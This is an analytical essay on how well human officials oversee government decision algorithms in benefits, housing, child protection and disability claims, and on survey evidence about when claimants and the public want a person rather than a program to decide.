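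The claim that people cannot oversee algorithms is too general. Green acknowledges that screeners in Allegheny County overrode many wrong scores, and the Colorado trial has since suggested that workers with a score did better than the score alone would have. Snow interviewed front-line staff for *From satisficing to artificing* and found that most combined the tool with their own judgement, some ignored it, and few deferred to it. Interviews are weak evidence about deference, however, because people may not notice when they defer to a program.

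*Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* proposes keeping human oversight but continuously assessing whether it works. The proposal resembles Green's position in requiring evidence that oversight works.

The argument about bad tools is harder to assess. Green supports it with examples, such as an Austrian employment service that praised its algorithm as objective but called it a mere "second opinion" when people complained. These examples show that agencies use the promise of human review as a defence, but not how often that promise leads an agency to adopt a tool it would otherwise have rejected.

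### Working conditions and scarce places

From 2014 to 2019, Polish employment offices used a program to sort jobseekers into three groups, which determined the help they could get. Staff could change the result but did so in fewer than one case in a hundred, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group. Automation bias may be one reason. *How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025), a study of the Polish system in the *Journal of European Social Policy*, argues that research has paid too much attention to such mental limitations and too little to the conditions in which staff work. The study identifies four kinds of influence on oversight: policy, the organisation, professionalism and technology.

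Australia's aged-care rules forbid humans from overriding the algorithm's decision, and its jobseeker software had no option for officials to keep a payment going, so more sceptical officials would have made no difference in either case.

Public descriptions of a system may omit such obstacles. According to one Dutch city's register of algorithms, caseworkers make the final decision when a rule-based program assesses welfare claims. In workshops reported in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026), eight municipal staff, ombudsmen and campaigners mapped how the system works and identified risks that were not apparent from the register alone, including wrongful refusals that people would be unable to contest. The workshops were designed to find possible failures and did not measure how often caseworkers correct the program.

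The number of overrides may also be limited. If a city has only a few places in supported housing, a caseworker who gives one to a family today can't give it to another family tomorrow. Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026) model this limit as a budget in *Budgeting Discretion*. Suppose a caseworker can override the standard rule once in the next two days. On any day there is a 50% chance that the rule already makes the best choice. Otherwise, an override would improve someone's welfare by 10 points on average. Saving the override for tomorrow is therefore worth 0.5 × 10, or 5 points, so the caseworker should use it today only for a gain of more than 5.

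It makes sense for a caseworker to save overrides if a few cases are far more urgent than the rest, and to use them early if the gains from overriding are all fairly similar. Doubling every gain also doubles the threshold for overriding, so the caseworker overrides exactly as often as before. An agency therefore can't tell from the number of overrides how much good they do.

Pokharel and colleagues compared the model with records from homelessness services in St. Louis, where caseworkers choose between emergency shelter and scarcer transitional housing. Overrides in favour of a type of accommodation were more common when places in it had just opened up. Overrides were also most common on Mondays and early in the financial year. The researchers inferred the standard rule from the records, so some "overrides" may be ordinary decisions that the inferred rule failed to predict, and staffing schedules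 could explain the calendar pattern. If the pattern is real, a family's chance of an exception depends partly on the day it arrives, and not only on the merits of its case.

### Software around a formally human decision

In 2026, Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) was testing a machine-learning model that helps choose which Universal Credit claims its staff should review. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reports that the department says a member of staff will always decide the selected cases. It also reports that some selection criteria will stay confidential to protect the benefit system.

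The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, found that only 21% of these reviews identify a payment error, so about 790 of every 1,000 people reviewed would have to prove their circumstances although their payments were correct. DWP replies that the review programme has already saved £1.7 billion. The 21% does not measure the new model's accuracy, and the figure is hard to judge without knowing how often reviewers would find errors in claims chosen at random. DWP could make that comparison because it already checks a random sample of claims every year for its fraud and error statistics.

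The official who reviews a flagged claim can correct a wrong flag but never sees the claims the model did not flag, including those of people being underpaid. The Administrative Fairness Lab also said that earlier DWP tools had disproportionately flagged older, disabled and non-UK claimants. Even if every review ended in a fair decision, these groups would still face a disproportionate number of reviews, which can be intrusive and stressful. DWP could mix randomly chosen claims with the flagged ones without telling staff which were which. It would then learn whether the model finds more errors than random selection does, and staff would have less reason to assume that a selected claimant had done something wrong.

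In the United States, examiners who make the first decision on a Social Security disability claim must use software that structures their reasoning, the Electronic Claims Analysis Tool (eCAT). *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* (Talbert, 2026) explains that eCAT takes them through the five legal steps on a series of screens with required fields. The tool then produces a standard explanation of the decision, which judges read if the claimant appeals. If the screens leave no room for a legally valid line of reasoning, the explanation will not contain it. A judge then cannot tell whether the examiner rejected that reasoning or never had a chance to use it.

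The Social Security Administration once updated eCAT so that examiners could no longer inadvertently base a decision on rule 204.00, which concerns claimants' capacity for work. The change may well have prevented mistakes, but Talbert objects that it altered how the legal standard worked in every case without a change to the regulation. In a stronger example, from immigration enforcement, the government removed "release" from the recommendations its risk software could make. One study estimated that this cut releases by half.

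Talbert does not show how many disability decisions eCAT changes. A fixed sequence of questions probably also stops tired examiners from skipping a step. A field where examiners can record reasons that the screens do not cover would be fairly easy to add while keeping that benefit.

### When review has helped

Review seems to work best when the reviewer has information that the program lacks. Allegheny's screeners had read the allegation and the family's records, so they had grounds to doubt a score that did not fit them. The caseworkers in Los Angeles saw only the question and the chatbot's suggestion, and had to check it from memory.

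Another promising method is to ask officials to decide before they see the program's answer. Green cites experiments in which this improved the combined result of person and program, but it has not always worked in real offices. The Swiss caseworkers gave their own estimates first and still directed their effort to the wrong people. Child-protection teams in Douglas County discussed each report first, and then usually looked for a flaw in any score that differed from their own judgment. Deciding first may make officials less likely to follow bad advice but also more likely to reject good advice, so whether it is worthwhile depends on which error does more harm.

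Training helps less than agencies might hope. According to Green, studies have found that it can reduce automation bias but not eliminate it.

Laboratory tasks probably make some failures look worse than they are and hide others. Participants usually cannot telephone the claimant, but they also don't have forty other cases waiting. Experimenters include many wrong answers to have something to measure, and some of the Los Angeles caseworkers saw 21 in a set of 45. A pension program might make one error in a thousand cases, and an official who has approved 999 correct results may not check the next one carefully. Most of these experiments also test people one at a time. *High-stakes team based public sector decision making and AI oversight* points out that the usual idea of a person "in the loop" does not fully account for decisions made by teams, as in many child-protection agencies.

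Agencies could test human review during ordinary work. Airport security systems insert images of fake weapons into X-ray scans to check whether staff notice them. A benefits agency could similarly add old files with known answers to an official's queue, some showing the program's correct result and others a wrong one. It could then count how many errors the official corrects and how many correct results the official overturns. This would work well for bound decisions. For a discretionary decision, such as whether someone had good cause for missing an appointment, the old file contains only another official's opinion, so the test would show whether the two officials agree but not which of them is right.

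## Surveys of what claimants and the public want a person to decide

People may want an official to decide their case even if officials correct few of a program's errors. Surveys can measure how common this wish is and what people would give up for it, but not whether officials or programs decide better. Many respondents are also answering questions about a hypothetical application that they will never make.

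### Speed against wrongful refusals

*Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants* (Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2025) provides the closest evidence on benefits, from three experiments with 3,249 people in the United States and Britain. In the first, 987 Americans, a fifth of them benefit claimants, read about an AI program that decided welfare applications one to six weeks faster than public servants, who took eight weeks, but made 5% to 30% more wrongful rejections. For each of the 36 combinations of speed and error, participants marked a scale from 0 ("definitely a public servant") to 100 ("definitely the AI program"). About half gave their own view, and the rest answered as they thought the other group (claimants or non-claimants) would.

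Those who gave their own view would accept about 2.4 percentage points more wrongful refusals to get a decision a week sooner. In the British experiment, with 1,462 people, the figure was 5 points. British participants were told that officials take four weeks, so a week was twice as large a share of the wait, which may explain why they valued it about twice as much.

Setting an error rate from these figures would be a mistake. If officials wrongly refuse 100 of every 1,000 applicants, "15% more false rejections" could mean either 115 wrongful refusals or 250. Dong and colleagues treat the answers as percentage points, but some participants may have read them as a relative increase. Few people would probably accept 150 more wrongful refusals to save three weeks if asked in those words.

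The comparison between claimants and non-claimants is safer, because both groups read the same text. In all 36 American combinations and all 20 British ones, claimants were less willing than non-claimants to let the program decide. The gap was modest, averaging 5.9 points in the United States and 5.7 in Britain. When the program was as fast and accurate as officials, the average British answer was 45.4, slightly in favour of officials. Individual answers typically differed from that average by almost 30 points, so many claimants must have been keener on the program than the average non-claimant.

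In the third experiment, 800 Americans, half of them claimants, chose between pairs of AI programs. Halving the wait raised a program's chance of being chosen by 19 percentage points among non-claimants but only 11 among claimants. Both groups cared much more about wrongful refusals. Dong and colleagues suggest that claimants may care about other things that non-claimants overlook, but did not ask what these were. Being able to talk to someone is an obvious possibility.

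When non-claimants guessed how willing claimants were to let the program decide, they overestimated by 6.4 points in the United States and 4.2 in Britain, where they earned a small bonus for each accurate guess. British claimants' guesses about non-claimants were off by only 0.9 points, which could be chance. American claimants were off by 4.8 points, so the difference in accuracy between claimants and non-claimants is much clearer in Britain. British non-claimants who had once claimed other benefits, or who knew claimants, did not guess noticeably better, so officials who design benefits systems shouldn't rely on knowing claimants to judge what claimants want.

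### Which decisions people would leave to a computer

No published survey seems to ask about pensions, benefits and child protection together. A Swedish survey from autumn 2024 comes closest for the first two, because it asked 1,801 residents about tax, which resembles a pension calculation, and about income support, the means-tested benefit of last resort. Sundberg, Wihlborg and Denk report the results in *Can Automation Increase Quality of Government?*

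| Share who agree, at least to some extent | Tax | Income support | Citizenship |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is appropriate for computers to decide | 77% | 29% | 25% |
| Decisions become more legally secure | 72% | 46% | 36% |
| Decisions become more impartial | 79% | 67% | 65% |
| People's situation gets less consideration | 75% | 75% | 76% |

About three quarters of respondents expected computers to consider people's situations less in all three areas, but for tax most of them didn't mind. They seem to object only where they think the individual situation should count, which resembles the legal distinction between bound and discretionary decisions. Familiarity may also matter, since nearly every adult in Sweden files a tax return and the tax agency is widely trusted. Under both explanations, people's views on automating pension decisions would be closer to their views on tax than on income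 support, but nobody has tested this.

Only 23% of respondents knew that computers make some public decisions, though the country's agencies issued about 121 million fully automated decisions in 2019. Most answers therefore describe what people expect from automation, even though many respondents have probably received an automated decision.

The results on child protection are more surprising. Kaun, Larsson and Masso (2024), in *Automation scenarios*, surveyed 4,501 people in Estonia, Germany and Sweden in 2021. One scenario described a program that sorted jobseekers into groups for training and support, and another a program that scored the risk that a child would suffer harm at home. On a scale from 1 to 4, the child-protection program got higher ratings in every country:

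| | Sorting jobseekers | Scoring risk to children |
|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 2.27 | 2.85 |
| Germany | 2.47 | 2.79 |
| Sweden | 2.35 | 2.90 |

A high score for a child led automatically to measures such as a home visit and an interview with social workers. People may well want a program to send someone to check on a child even if they would never let it remove one. Respondents may also have pictured themselves as the jobseeker and somebody else as the parent. Only 15% to 17% of those invited took part, so the exact averages matter less than the pattern.

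A Finnish experiment varied how much a person was involved in automated decisions in child protection services. *Algorithmic governance* (2025) compares the judgments of 3,245 citizens and 842 senior public administrators. Both groups considered the decisions more legitimate when the algorithm was transparent and when a person had discretion. The effects were larger among the administrators, although *AI in the Public Eye*, an earlier paper from the project, had predicted that citizens would care more than civil servants about disclosure of the algorithm. The earlier paper describes the decisions as assessments of what a family needs, so this experiment does not cover removal either.

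### What people think a person can see

In *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026) asked each of 777 Americans about one of four decisions, none of which concerned benefits, and let them explain their answers.

| Share who find it acceptable | A person decides | An automated system decides |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 76% | 44% |
| Mortgage | 73% | 46% |
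| Prison sentence | 46% | 33% |
| Health insurance premium | 49% | 48% |

The gap in acceptance between human and algorithmic decisions was much larger for hiring and mortgages than for prison, which suggests that high stakes are not the main reason people want a person to decide. In the prison scenario, fewer than half of the participants found it acceptable even for a person to predict whether an offender would commit another crime.

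Participants thought a person could recognise an applicant's social skills, or see that a borrower who looks risky on paper has recovered from a bad period. One participant wrote that young adults, immigrants and gig workers may simply lack a long credit history. Another valued employees who had probably been "in the same shoes as the applicant", a view that resembles the philosophical argument from role reversal. But participants complained that people are prejudiced, have bad days and may be under pressure to meet quotas.

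These answers include both parts of the argument for individual justice, which are that a person notices facts missing from the data and that a person may set the data aside and make an exception. A participant in the mortgage scenario made the second point.

### A person to decide, to hear an appeal or to explain

Someone who wants "a human involved" may want a person to make the decision, a person to appeal to, or a person to explain the result. Most surveys do not separate these wishes. The best attempt is an experiment on hiring, in which 1,919 American job seekers each made eight choices between two AI systems that might evaluate them. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) report it in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*

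| Feature of the system | Increase in the chance of being chosen |
|---|---|
| A person decides after suggestions from the AI | 28.7 points |
| A person decides among those the AI lets through | 25.7 points |
| A person reviews a rejection on request | 15.6 points |
| Applicants can ask for a person from the start | 12.9 points |
| A meaningful explanation | 12.8 points |
| An independent check for bias | 6.8 points |
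| 10% of qualified applicants wrongly rejected instead of 30% | 28.5 points |

Job seekers valued a human decision most, but they also valued the other features separately. On average, they valued having a person decide about as much as sparing 200 of every 1,000 qualified applicants a wrongful rejection. This compares two averages, so it doesn't show that any particular job seeker would accept the exchange.

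Participants valued an appeal about as much when the system wrongly rejected 10% of qualified applicants as when it rejected 30%. If they valued appeals only for correcting mistakes, an appeal should have been worth roughly three times as much to them at the higher rate. Wang and colleagues think that applicants may value procedure partly for its own sake. This is plausible, but the description omitted how often appeals succeed, and some participants may have preferred whichever system had more features marked "Available".

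An appeal had less influence in the British benefits experiment. Dong and colleagues told some participants that a claimant could appeal to public servants. The participants believed this, but it did not significantly change their willingness to let the program decide. The two results are compatible because an appeal can make one automated system more attractive than another and still be a poor substitute for having an official make the original decision.

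The wish for a person to *explain* a decision is the least studied. The explanation in the hiring experiment could have come from a person or a machine. In another experiment, with 4,250 participants and three public decisions, giving reasons made both human and automated decisions seem fairer. Reasons specific to the case removed most of the difference in perceived fairness between the two. A good letter may therefore satisfy much of the demand for an explanation. But a claimant can't ask a letter questions, and none of these experiments compared the same explanation on paper and over the telephone.

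### Whether people change their minds

Support for automation changes when people learn how it compares with officials. In the benefits experiments, participants became more willing to use the program as it got faster and less willing as it made more mistakes. But the program never made fewer mistakes than officials, so these results don't show how claimants would react to one that wrongly refused fewer people. Bansak and Paulson (2024), in *Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers*, gave about 9,000 people error rates for both kinds of decision-maker in bail and loan cases. Respondents cared most about how many defendants committed crimes or how many borrowers defaulted, and least about whether errors fell equally on white and minority defendants or applicants. These respondents were judging decisions about other people, so claimants might rank these concerns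 differently.

Without accuracy figures, people rely on assumptions. *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens* (2025), a study of a chatbot for American food assistance, found that some participants assumed, without comparative evidence, that caseworkers were more accurate. The study questions whether publishing accuracy figures would overcome such beliefs, but the experiments with stated error rates suggest it would shift at least some of them.

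People's views also depend on what they are told about AI. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, showed 1,198 people in Britain short texts about tax, welfare and bail. Trust in government averaged 3.71 on a seven-point scale after a text describing the benefits of AI, compared with 3.21 after a text about human officials. The feeling of losing control was also 0.36 points higher. When the text also warned that AI decisions are hard to contest, that feeling averaged 5.36, compared with 4.14 for human officials, and trust fell below its level for human officials. Warnings about dependence on AI and about its opacity had similar effects. However, none of the texts warned that officials can also be slow, opaque and hard to challenge.

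In Norway, by contrast, citizens became more supportive of AI overall after learning about and discussing its use in a welfare-to-work programme, refugee placement and parole (Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues, 2024, *Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector*). An agency could probably raise or lower support by choosing what to tell people, so the reliability of a survey that follows a briefing depends on the quality of the briefing.

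None of the benefits experiments told participants whether they had won or lost, but evidence from other settings suggests that the outcome strongly affects how people judge a decision. In *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2020), online workers rated an algorithm as fairer when it decided in their favour, and this effect was larger than that of learning that the algorithm was very biased against certain groups. So if people are satisfied when a computer grants their pensions, that is weak evidence that they would accept a refusal from it.

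### How much weight the answers can bear

Claimants barely affect the average result of a representative survey. Suppose non-claimants give automation an average of 45 points and claimants give it 39. If a fifth of the respondents are claimants, the overall average is 43.8, only 1.2 points below the non-claimants' average. An agency that follows the overall average is mostly following people who will not receive the decision. It should at least survey enough claimants to report their answers separately, as Dong and colleagues did.

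Non-claimants still have a legitimate say in how much the state should spend on officials, since they pay for the system and may need it one day. Claimants' own answers should count for much more on whether they feel heard, or would rather wait two more weeks for a person to decide. Neither group's preferences show which method makes fewer mistakes, and a majority in favour of automation would not justify denying someone a hearing that the law requires.

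Even a separate survey of claimants leaves some people out. Dong and colleagues recruited claimants through a website that pays people to take part in research, so people who struggle with online forms were probably underrepresented. In child protection, the people most affected are parents under investigation and their children, and none of these surveys reports their answers separately. AUTO-WELF finds that affected people and caseworkers rarely take part directly in designing welfare automation.

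Claimants' actual choices would be better evidence than their answers about a hypothetical program. Norway's welfare agency already lets applicants ask for a case worker. If it gave a random half of them more prominent notice of this right, along with the expected wait, it could count how many were willing to wait for a person.
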